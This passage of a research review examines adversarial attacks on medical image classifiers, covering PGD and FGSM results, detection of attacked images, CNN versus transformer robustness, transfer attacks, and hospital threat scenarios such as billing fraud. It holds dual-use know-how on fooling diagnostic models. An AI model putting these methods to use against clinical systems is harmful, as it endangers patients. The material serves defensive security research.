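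The ImageNet results of Benz and colleagues are a closer comparison, because they also attacked a ResNet-50 with 20-step PGD and counted any wrong label as a success. At 0.3/255, their network kept 13.7% accuracy, while the chest X-ray network kept 0.6%. At 1/255, both had almost no accuracy left. The X-rays were therefore easier to attack, but the gap is far smaller than the contrast between 1/255 and 8/255 suggests. The gap could be somewhat wider, because Ma and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1. If they applied the budget on that scale, the real changes to the X-rays were half as large as stated.

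The X-ray network was also a poor classifier. Its accuracy was 94.0% on clean images, but its AUROC was 0.61, not far above guessing. That combination usually means one class is much more common than the other and the network mostly predicts the common one.

The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites another set of results as evidence that medical networks are less stable than those trained on photographs. The results come from PGD attacks at ε = 0.004, or about 1/255, on pre-trained VGG16 networks that classified images as cancer or non-cancer. Accuracy fell to 25.6% for lung nodules on CT scans, 23.9% for breast lesions on mammograms and 6.4% for brain lesions on MRI scans. With the same attack settings, VGG16 kept 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% on MNIST.

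The attack probably succeeded almost completely on all three kinds of scan, although the figures make MRI look the most fragile. Clean accuracy was 75.4% on CT, 76.4% on mammograms and 93.6% on MRI, so the networks misclassified 24.6%, 23.6% and 6.4% of images before any attack. These error rates nearly equal the accuracies under attack, which would happen if the attack pushed each image away from the network's own prediction instead of the true label. With two classes, a fully successful attack of this kind would make every correct answer wrong and every wrong answer correct.

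A simpler problem with the comparison to CIFAR-10 and MNIST is image size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an MNIST image has 784. If the scans entered VGG16 at its usual 224×224 pixels in three channels, each had 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker could then change far more values at the same ε. Photographs at the same resolution would have been a fairer control.

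In the VGG16 experiment, removing the 20% of test images whose predictions were easiest to change raised accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for CT, 3.7 for mammograms and 5.2 for MRI. A clinic could send such images to a radiologist even if attacks were not a concern.

### Which properties of medical images matter

Ma and colleagues mainly blame networks that are too large for the task. They measured how the loss changed as they moved an image by up to 8/255 in each of two directions, one from the gradient of the network under attack and the other from separately trained networks. The loss rose steeply around medical images but stayed nearly flat around photographs. They argue that this steepness comes from using ResNet-50, which was designed to separate 1,000 classes, for a simple two-class task.

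However, larger logits can steepen the loss without moving the decision boundary, so a steep loss does not prove that the boundary is close. Ma and colleagues trained their networks for 300 epochs, which could have produced large logits. Their attacks succeeded with small perturbation budgets, which is better evidence of fragility than the shape of the loss.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, investigated whether smaller networks are harder to attack when they classify medical images. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, summarise research on this question as showing that simpler networks are more robust. In their own tests on skin lesions, however, the small MobileNetV2 was the least robust network after adversarial training. Mądry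 and colleagues had also found that adversarial training needs a network with more capacity than ordinary training does, so a smaller network could be a poor choice for a hospital that plans to use this defence.

The other cause that Ma and colleagues propose is fine texture. They mapped the pixels that most affected the loss and found that these covered a larger area in some medical images than in photographs, which would give an attacker more sensitive pixels to change. Their evidence is a handful of example images, and they acknowledge that photographs can have complex textures too.

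Having few classes should make medical classifiers harder to attack. Ma and colleagues tested this by adding "mass" and then "nodule" to the chest X-ray task. Under FGSM at 0.3/255, accuracy was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%, but too little to explain the difference. The type of class may matter as much as the number, though. Radiologists distinguish a nodule from a mass mainly by size, so an attacker may need only a small change to turn one into the other.

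There is little direct evidence for the popular explanation that standardised views make medical images more susceptible to adversarial attacks. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) cites Dong and colleagues for the suggestion that medical images are more susceptible because they are highly standardised and their foreground and background overlap. A researcher could test the effect of standardisation by training one network on aligned X-rays and another on the same X-rays with random shifts and rotations, then comparing the smallest changes to an image that fool each network.

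A shortage of images cannot be the main cause of the fragility. Ma and colleagues had 75,397 training images for the retina task and 53,219 for chest X-rays, and both networks still failed completely. Small datasets may matter more for how well adversarial training works, and the closest evidence comes from the small non-medical datasets in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*.

Published attacks on greyscale images could look stronger than they would be in practice. An X-ray file holds one value per pixel, while a network pre-trained on photographs takes three, so software usually copies the value into all three channels. An attack on the network's input can change each copy separately and produce a faintly coloured X-ray, which a greyscale file cannot store. At 224×224 pixels, an attacker who can alter only the file can change 50,176 values instead of 150,528. Ma and colleagues used three-channel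 inputs for all their images, so their X-ray attack may have changed the channels separately.

A retina photograph may be several thousand pixels wide before software shrinks it to 224×224. Most studies attack the small version, which assumes that the attacker can alter the image after it is resized and before it reaches the network. A change to the original file would have to survive the shrinking. The kidney slides were cut into tiles instead, so an attacker would have to alter enough of the 100 sampled tiles to change their average score.

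Undefended networks seem to fail under attack whether or not they were pre-trained on ImageNet. The pre-trained networks of Ma and colleagues lost nearly all their accuracy. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, trained four small networks from scratch, and these also deteriorated sharply. No study here attacked the same medical network trained with and without pre-training, so pre-training could still affect how large an attack has to be to make a network fail.

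### Why the attacks were easy to detect

Ma and colleagues also found that simple detectors could recognise the attacked images. One detector used kernel density, which measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images from the predicted class:

density = average over i of exp( −‖z(x) − z(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

Here z(x) is the feature vector of the image, xᵢ is a training image from the class and σ sets the scale. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, while one at 3σ adds only 0.0001. An image far from all the others therefore has a density close to zero.

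This detector had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every attack and dataset. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that used the network's second-to-last layer scored at least 0.98. For retina images and X-rays, a version trained only on FGSM examples also separated PGD and Carlini-Wagner examples perfectly from clean images. A detector based on distances to an image's nearest neighbours was less reliable, scoring only 0.65 for FGSM on skin images. According to Ma and colleagues, the best detectors of the time often scored below 0.80 on photographs against some of these attacks.

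They attribute this to the attack changing parts of the image unrelated to the disease. Medical images produced simple patterns in the network's deeper layers, often confined to a small area, so even a slight disturbance elsewhere stood out. They also mapped the regions that influenced each prediction. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the network's focus from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat, whereas in medical images the focus moved from the lesion to irrelevant regions.

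The steep loss may also be part of the reason. PGD usually keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed. If the loss rises quickly, the attack can push an image's features far beyond the decision boundary, where there are few ordinary images. An attack that stopped as soon as the label changed might be harder to detect. Ma and colleagues did not test this.

By contrast, Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the maps of influential regions did not change under attack in ResNet-50 classifiers for skin and retina images. The perturbations often traced the shape of the lesion or the eye, and some added dark blotches to the retina that resembled signs of diabetic retinopathy. Wasserman suggests that imitating disease could make attacks easier to detect. Both accounts rely on looking at selected images,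 so neither is well established.

The high detection scores are also for attacks that ignore the detector. The logit-matching attack that Tramèr and colleagues used on another detector could work against kernel density, which depends only on the network's features. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks aimed at diseased regions could produce features that look normal.

### Five convolutional networks on skin lesions

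Neethunath and colleagues provide the broadest medical comparison of convolutional networks with and without adversarial training. They used 3,297 close-up photographs of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant, and kept 660 for testing. DenseNet121, one of the five networks, passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. They used ten-step PGD at 2/255 for adversarial training and tested the networks at 4/255. They call their strongest test AutoAttack, but it included only two of that suite's four attacks, AutoPGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack.

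| Network | Undefended, clean | Undefended, strongest test | Defended, clean | Defended, FGSM | Defended, PGD | Defended, strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 66.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 19.9% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 46.1% | 7.4% |
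| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 12.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 78.6% | 73.8% |

ConvNeXt's 27-point lead over DenseNet121 is too large to come from the choice of test images. The order also resembles the one in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, where a ConvNeXt ranked first, ResNet-50 was in the lower half and a small EfficientNet came last. This resemblance is the best sign so far that a ranking from photographs can carry over to a medical task.

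But adversarial training seems to have gone wrong for most of the other networks. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 were 15 to 34 points more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a proper attack should never raise accuracy. EfficientNet-B2's clean accuracy was 46.5%, lower than the about 55% it would get by labelling every lesion benign.

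The networks may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation. In a two-class task, an attack on a benign lesion always pushes the image towards "malignant", and an attack on a malignant lesion pushes it towards "benign". A network that detects the direction of the push can infer the true label, but not when the image is clean or the attack is stronger. This would explain the pattern in the table, although the paper does not test for it.

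Neethunath and colleagues trained all five networks with the same recipe, using the Adam optimiser and one learning rate. Bai and colleagues found that a related optimiser made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse, while DeiT-S needed it to do well. ConvNeXt may therefore have performed best because the recipe suited it. Neethunath and colleagues also trained each network only once, and they acknowledge that repeated runs are needed.

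One study suggests that depthwise-separable convolutions may make MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 fragile. But ConvNeXt also uses depthwise convolutions, and it was more robust in the same study. MobileNetV2 is much smaller than ConvNeXt, so size could explain the gap between them at least as well.

The benchmark contains neither a VGG nor a vision transformer. *Enhancing the adversarial robustness in medical image classification* (Kanca, Ayas and colleagues, 2025) studies models based on vision transformers. *Robustness of SEViT and MedViTV2 models under MI-FGSM attacks* (Akinci Hazir and Ayas, 2025) compares two networks for medical images under an iterative attack that carries momentum from one step to the next. Adversarial training prevented the collapse seen in the undefended networks, and SEViT did better than MedViTV2 after this training.

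### Transformers on blood cells and small medical images

Hasan and colleagues compared MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, with two transformers, ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny. All three started from ImageNet weights and classified single blood cells as infected with malaria or not. The dataset had 27,558 images, split evenly between the classes.

Under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, ViT-Tiny kept about 61% accuracy. Under 20-step PGD at 0.03, all three networks fell to 0%, meaning they misclassified every image, whereas guessing between the two classes would give 50%. A budget of 0.03 is too large to reveal a difference between undefended networks. On the kidney slides, the vision transformer was ahead at budgets of 0.0015 and below, at most a twentieth of that size.

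Hasan and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores a network's weights as 8-bit integers so that it fits on a small device. Under FGSM, the quantised Swin-Tiny kept 68% accuracy, compared with 15% for the original. PGD removed this apparent protection, which they attribute to gradient masking, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. But they describe taking the gradients from the original network, before any rounding. If that is accurate, the attack was transferred from the original network to the quantised one, and zero gradients cannot explain the apparent protection.

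The transformer had a small advantage on blurred images. At the strongest blur, Swin-Tiny was 98.2% accurate and MobileNetV3 was 95.9%. This agrees with the results on photographs, where DeiT-S kept its lead on corrupted images even after Bai and colleagues matched the training.

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero worked with much less data, only 50 training images per class. They used seven datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images that includes blood cells, chest X-rays and skin lesions. Their main network, ZACH-ViT, is a small transformer without position vectors or a class token. It averages the patch vectors instead, on the theory that a patch's position matters less in many medical images than in photographs. They compared it with two other transformers, Minimal-ViT and TransMIL, and with ABMIL, which scores the patches and combines them in a weighted average.

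They averaged the results over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and over five training runs. The table gives each network's average rank across the seven datasets, where 1 is best.

| Network | Clean | Blur, noise and other corruptions | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
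| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

ABMIL ranked last under FGSM but first under PGD, so the ranking depended on the attack. ZACH-ViT ranked first under FGSM although it was best on only one of the seven datasets, because it was usually second. The ranks also make small differences look important. On skin lesions under PGD, for example, ZACH-ViT scored 0.074 and ABMIL 0.073, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.026.

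None of the four networks was useful under attack. ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its clean performance under ordinary corruptions, but only 23% under FGSM and 18% under PGD. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero say that the design does not solve adversarial robustness. Their experiment included no standard convolutional network, so it cannot show whether transformers are more robust than CNNs on these images.

### Where the medical studies agree and conflict

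The table brings together the main white-box results. Percentages are accuracies under attack, and the networks are undefended unless the table says otherwise.

| Study | Images | Networks | Pre-training | Attack and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Retina, chest X-ray, skin | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | PGD, 1/255 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Figures cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* | CT, mammogram, MRI | VGG16 | Yes | PGD, 0.004 | 25.6%, 23.9%, 6.4% |
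| Wasserman | Skin | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | PGD, 0.01 | 0% |
| Wasserman | Chest X-ray | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | PGD, 0.32 | 80.5% |
| Neethunath and colleagues | Skin | Five CNNs | Not stated | AutoPGD and Square Attack, 4/255 | 0.0% to 12.7%; 0.2% to 73.8% after adversarial training |
| Hasan and colleagues | Blood cells | MobileNetV3, ViT-Tiny, Swin-Tiny | ImageNet | PGD, 0.03 | 0% for all three |
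| Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero | Seven MedMNIST sets | Four small networks | None | PGD, mean of 1 to 8/255 | AUROC or F1 score of 0.01 to 0.31 |

With one exception, undefended networks lost most or all of their accuracy, whatever the architecture, the type of image or the pre-training. This matches the results on ImageNet, where every undefended network failed at 4/255. Adversarial training also helped in the studies that tried it, although by very different amounts.

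The exception is Wasserman's chest X-ray network, which kept 80.5% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.32. Ma and colleagues reduced their network's accuracy to zero with about a hundredth of that budget or less. Both studies used a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, the same public X-ray collection, the same disease and the same attack (PGD), so none of these can explain the difference. Wasserman also tested InceptionResNetV2, another convolutional network, on the same task, and it remained usable only up to a budget of about 0.005.

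An undefended network should not stay accurate when pixels change by a third of their full range. One possible explanation is a mismatch of scales, since a budget of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 255 is only 0.00125 of the range. Another is that the network labels almost every X-ray as healthy, which would keep its accuracy near the share of healthy images under any attack that fails to change those labels. Wasserman's ResNet-50 ended at 80.5% both with and without an added attention block, which fits the second explanation.

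The attention block made ResNet-50 more robust on skin and retina images but lowered its clean accuracy by one to three points. In InceptionResNetV2, the block made almost no difference to robustness on those images and clearly lowered it on chest X-rays. Adding attention to a CNN therefore does not reliably give it the robustness advantage that early studies of photographs reported for transformers.

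The medical studies also have conflicting results on transformers. An undefended vision transformer was more robust than ResNet on kidney slides, less robust than ResNet-50 and VGG16 on skin diseases, and no better than a small CNN on blood cells. Different attack budgets could explain why the kidney and blood-cell results conflict. The skin-disease study did not report its budget, so its result could come from the images, the attack or the training. To identify the cause, researchers would have to test the same networks on all three kinds of image, with the same pre-training and budgets from about 0.0005 to 4/255.

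## Attacks built on one network and used against another

An outside attacker rarely has the weights that a white-box attack needs. The attacker can instead download or train a substitute network, called the surrogate, and rely on adversarial examples made on it to transfer to the deployed network, called the target.

If attacks built on common networks rarely fooled an unusual one, a hospital could protect itself by choosing an architecture that attackers were unlikely to copy, or by combining two very different architectures. CNNs and vision transformers are the obvious pair to try.

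### Transfer between CNNs and transformers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer between vision transformers, ResNets and BiT, the ResNet variant with extra pre-training that also appeared in the kidney study. For each pair of networks they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, so errors made before the attack could not count as successes. They ran FGSM, PGD and an iterative attack with momentum on the surrogate, then kept the highest of the three success rates on the target. These are some of the ImageNet results, at a budget of 0.062 (about 16/255):

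| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Attacks transferred easily between two ResNets or two vision transformers, but much less easily between a ResNet and a transformer. Attacks built on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 almost twice as often as attacks built on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16, so a transformer is the better surrogate for an attacker who does not know the target.

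Self-attention cannot fully explain low transfer, because attacks built on BiT-50, a convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 only 24.7% of the time. Transfer could also be low between two transformers. Attacks built on ViT-B/16 fooled a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images only 39.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the 224-pixel version. Differences in training and image size may therefore reduce transfer about as much as differences in architecture do.

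White-box PGD at the same budget still reduced all seven of the ImageNet networks in the study to 0% accuracy.

### A transformer and a CNN in one system

Because transfer was low, Mahmood and colleagues built a defence that pairs a ViT-L/16 with a large BiT and picks one of them at random for each image. They preferred this to requiring both networks to agree, because that rule typically rejects many clean images.

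On ImageNet, a momentum attack built on the transformer fools the transformer every time and the BiT 26.3% of the time. If one of the two networks is selected at random, the average success rate is (100 + 26.3) / 2, or about 63%. This simple calculation makes the pair look fairly safe, with a robust accuracy of about 37%, even though neither network is robust on its own.

Mahmood and colleagues showed why this is wrong. An attacker who knows both members can attack them at once, by moving each pixel along the sign of a combined gradient:

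a₁ · ∇L_CNN + a₂ · φ ⊙ ∇L_ViT

Here φ is a map of how much the transformer's attention draws on each pixel, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and a₁ and a₂ set the weight of each network. The attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. A ViT-L/16 paired with a ResNet-164 did no better, keeping 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The attack's weights needed careful tuning. On CIFAR-10, the best setting gave the transformer 0.998 and the BiT 0.0002, presumably because the two networks' gradients differ greatly in size. With equal weights, the ensemble kept 47.5% accuracy instead of 26%, so a test without tuning would have overstated the defence.

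The ensemble did much better against attackers without the weights. The RayS attack uses only the predicted label and up to 10,000 queries per image. Under this attack, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 66.5 points higher than a single network's on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. In a harder test, the attacker labelled all the CIFAR-10 training images by querying the ensemble, then trained a transformer on those labels as a surrogate. The ensemble kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single network. Clean accuracy did not fall, since both members were already accurate.

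Some of the gain against RayS may come from the random choice of network rather than the mix of architectures. RayS searches for the decision boundary by comparing answers to its queries, and a system that switches networks between queries gives inconsistent answers. An attacker could repeat each query several times to learn both networks' answers. Random selection is also weak if the attacker can resubmit an image. An image that fools only one of the two networks has a 50% chance of succeeding on a single try and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

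### Newer attacks close much of the gap

The transfer rates from 2021 depend on the attacks available then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for four of them.

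| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

Iterative FGSM fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images, but Wang and colleagues found that it overfits to the surrogate, exploiting details other networks do not share. Momentum steadies the search. MEF looks for perturbations that still work when the image shifts slightly, and OPS uses gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies. Perturbations that work under these variations are less tied to one network.

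With the basic attack, a ViT looks well protected against an attacker who has only a ResNet-50, while VGG-16 looks much more exposed. With OPS, the gap shrinks to eight points. The OPS perturbations would probably also fool an ensemble of the two, even if the attacker did not know which models it contained.

Diffusion purification did no better. The attack success rate rose from 8.7% to 88.9%, even though the attacker used only ResNet-50 and never computed a gradient through the purifier. The earlier chest X-ray tests of purification used ordinary attacks such as PGD, so they may overstate its protection even against attackers without access to the target network.

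The adversarially trained network resisted OPS best. The study's formula counts every wrong answer, so the network's error rate of about 40% under the weak attacks probably comes mostly from images it already misclassified without an attack. If so, OPS made it misclassify roughly a third of the images it had classified correctly.

Other researchers design attacks against both convolutional networks and transformers from the start. In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train an image generator on attention maps from a VGG and a ViT, so that it changes regions both networks depend on.

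Medical networks may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks because so many start from the same public weights. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) compared ImageNet pre-training with random starting weights on eye, radiology and pathology images. Pre-training could sharply increase transfer from surrogate to target, even when their architectures differed. The increase was largest where pre-training improved performance most. Hospitals with few images therefore face a trade-off between performance and robustness, since they have the most to gain from pre-training. Using an unusual architecture would not remove the problem if it were also pre-trained on ImageNet.

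### Seven networks on four medical datasets

The largest recent medical comparison, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that attacks transfer between networks at very high rates, especially among transformers. It compared four CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). The images came from PathMNIST (tissue, nine classes), DermaMNIST (skin lesions, seven classes), RetinaMNIST (eye disease, five classes) and CheXpert (chest X-rays, on which the network marks each of 14 findings as present or absent).

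The study ran seven attacks at perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32/255. Six were FGSM, PGD and four iterative variants of FGSM, three of which use momentum. The seventh combined gradients from several networks. Each network served as the surrogate for attacks on every network in its family, including itself, making 16 CNN pairs and 9 transformer pairs. Across four datasets, five budgets and seven attacks, these 25 pairs give 3,500 configurations.

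| Mean attack success rate | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, range over the budgets | 93.1% to 94.1% | 99.5% to 100.0% |
| Black-box, range over the budgets | 75.5% to 79.0% | 91.4% to 92.8% |
| Black-box, range over pairs of networks | 72.0% to 82.4% | 91.1% to 93.4% |

Among the CNNs, attacks succeeded least often against ResNet-50 (72.0% to 73.5%) and most often against Inception-v3 (81.2% to 82.4%), with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 in between. The results for chest X-rays were unusual, as black-box attacks succeeded only 52.8% of the time against the CNNs but 100% of the time against the transformers. Curl and colleagues suggest that marking several findings at once made it harder for attacks to transfer between CNNs.

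One study concludes that an attacker with access to any one vision transformer could fool other transformers more than 91% of the time. It also finds almost no correlation between attack success and the size or visibility of the perturbation, and argues against judging robustness by success rate alone.

The study never used a CNN to attack a transformer or the reverse, so it cannot show whether an unusual architecture or a mixed ensemble helps. Its success rates for attacks within a family are also doubtful because of its method.

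### Errors present before the attack

Curl and colleagues used networks with ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. ImageNet's classes include dogs and teapots but no tissue types, so the networks' predictions on PathMNIST would be mostly wrong before any attack, whether the researchers kept the original output layer or replaced it with an untrained one. They do not report clean accuracy, and they count every image misclassified after the attack as a success, even if it was also misclassified before.

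Let e be the share of images the network gets wrong before the attack, and a the share of the remaining images that the attack fools. If the attack corrects no existing errors, the reported success rate is

S = e + (1 − e) · a

If the network already misclassifies 78% of the images without an attack (e = 78%), an attack that fools it on only 5% of the rest has a reported success rate of 79.1%. An attack that fools it on 20% of the rest has a rate of 82.4%, and a white-box attack that fools it on all of them reaches 100%. The reported rate would therefore be high everywhere and would barely rise with a larger perturbation budget, as in the study.

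Uniform random guessing gives error rates of 89%, 86% and 80% for nine, seven and five classes, and 50% for whether a finding is present. The average of these four rates is 76%, which is within the range of black-box rates for the CNNs. The match may be a coincidence, since an untrained layer tends to favour some classes over others and the paper does not explain how it scored the X-rays. But it shows that rates near 80% could occur with almost no transfer.

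Averaged over all the networks and medical datasets, the six attacks that used a single surrogate had black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. In tests on photographs by Wang and colleagues, four of these attacks had success rates ranging from 36.5% to 70.8% against VGG-16. Because the attacks differ so much on photographs, their similarity on medical images also suggests that something other than the attack determines the result.

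The seventh attack reached 92.3% in the black-box setting, but it combined gradients from all the networks in the family. The researchers do not mention leaving out the target each time. If they included it, the attacker had the target's own gradients, which would explain why the rate was so close to the 93.4% this attack reached in the white-box setting.

The low correlation with perturbation size has the same weakness, because a success rate that barely changes cannot correlate strongly with anything. Transformers may also have had higher success rates only because they misclassified more clean images. To measure transfer, researchers would have to fine-tune all seven networks on each dataset and count only the images that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly, as Mahmood and colleagues did on photographs.

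### Robust networks as surrogates

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but it can also make the network a better surrogate for attacking others. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 CNNs and vision transformers on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 2/255. They used a form of adversarial training that needs less compute because it repeats each batch four times and uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. They compared these networks with public versions that had ordinary training.

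The transfer experiment used four small networks as surrogates (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger ones as targets, each with both kinds of training. The attack was momentum integrated gradients (MIG), applied to 2,000 photographs at 16/255. MIG averages the gradient over 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's value.

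The table shows the targets' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means stronger transfer. The first four rows are averages calculated from the published results for each pair. Without an attack, the targets' accuracy averaged 78.3% with ordinary training and 64.3% with adversarial training.

| Surrogate and target | Ordinary to ordinary | Ordinary to adversarially trained | Adversarially trained to ordinary | Both adversarially trained |
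|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN to CNN | 27.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| CNN to ViT | 52.4% | 54.9% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| ViT to CNN | 41.1% | 49.4% | 34.3% | 23.8% |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9% | 48.3% | 39.5% | 6.9% |
| All pairs | 32.9% | 48.1% | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks built on an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by only 6 points more than attacks built on an ordinary surrogate. Against adversarially trained targets, the difference was 35 points. The danger is therefore mainly to hospitals that use adversarial training, if the attacker also has an adversarially trained network. The target still did better when one network was a CNN and the other a transformer, but it got less than a quarter of its answers right.

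Some closely related networks were exceptions. The ordinary DenseNet121 was a better surrogate than the adversarially trained one for attacking an ordinary DenseNet201, and the ordinary ViT-Tiny was likewise better than its adversarially trained version for attacking an ordinary ViT-Base. The ViT result is the only test from one transformer to another, so the fourth row of the table is based on a single pair of architectures.

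Awad and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the features the networks learn. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. Other networks also need to recognise the body and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts them should transfer more widely. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is a few example images.

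The attack budget was eight times the training budget, and even a white-box attack at 5/255 left most of the adversarially trained networks with less than 13% accuracy. The experiment therefore tested the defence far outside the range it was designed for. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the more usual budget of 4/255 on ImageNet and found that adversarial training stopped most black-box attacks. The success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a network trained with a 2020 method.

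Robust surrogates still helped the attacker at that budget, but much less, raising success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. The largest gain that Djilani and colleagues highlight was for BASES, which weights several surrogates according to the target's outputs. Robust surrogates raised its success rate against the most robust networks from 1.26% to 12.55%.

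Both studies raise a problem with releasing robust networks publicly. Hospitals can build on the published weights, but attackers can also use them as a surrogate that works against similar defences. Awad and colleagues want researchers to measure both how well a network resists attack and how well attacks built on it transfer to other networks. Djilani and colleagues checked the 20 leading ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of their developers had examined whether the design could help black-box attackers.

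Withholding one more robust network would change little, because attackers can already download many, including the 36 from *Defense That Attacks*. A hospital can keep its own fine-tuned weights private, but neither study tested whether attacks built on a public robust network still work well against a version fine-tuned on medical images.

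## What an attacker could do in a hospital

A realistic threat model has to cover who would gain from a wrong diagnosis, where that person could alter the image, and what they know about the hospital's classifier. A good surrogate network is useless to an attacker who has nothing to gain or cannot get an altered image to the classifier.

### Who gains from a wrong answer

One estimate put the cost of medical fraud in the United States in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Payment there often depends on the diagnosis code a clinic enters, and some clinics choose codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies. Finlayson and Kohane expected insurers to respond by requiring software to confirm certain diagnoses, which would give dishonest clinics a reason to fool the software.

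These examples are hypothetical. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure could add noise to photographs of harmless moles so that the insurer's classifier classifies them as needing surgery. A company testing a cancer drug could alter chest scans so that the software measuring the tumours shows a better response. An insurer could alter retina photographs that show mild disease to reduce the number of operations it has to cover.

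Attackers may also have motives other than billing. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* considers researchers who alter data to make a model look more accurate than it is. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) suggests that someone could add signs of cancer to a political candidate's scan, or alter a few scans in an archive and demand payment for revealing which ones.

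The aims in the table come from these papers. The last column is an inference from each party's position.

| Attacker | Aim | Where they can change the image | Likely knowledge of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic billing an insurer | Payment for unnecessary procedures | At capture, or in the file before submission | The answers to its own submissions |
| Company running a drug trial | A better trial result | In the trial's image files | Possibly a copy of the software |
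| Insurer | Fewer operations to pay for | After receiving the image | Complete, if it runs the classifier |
| Outside intruder | Extortion, or harm to a patient | On the network or in the archive | Little, unless they also steal the model |

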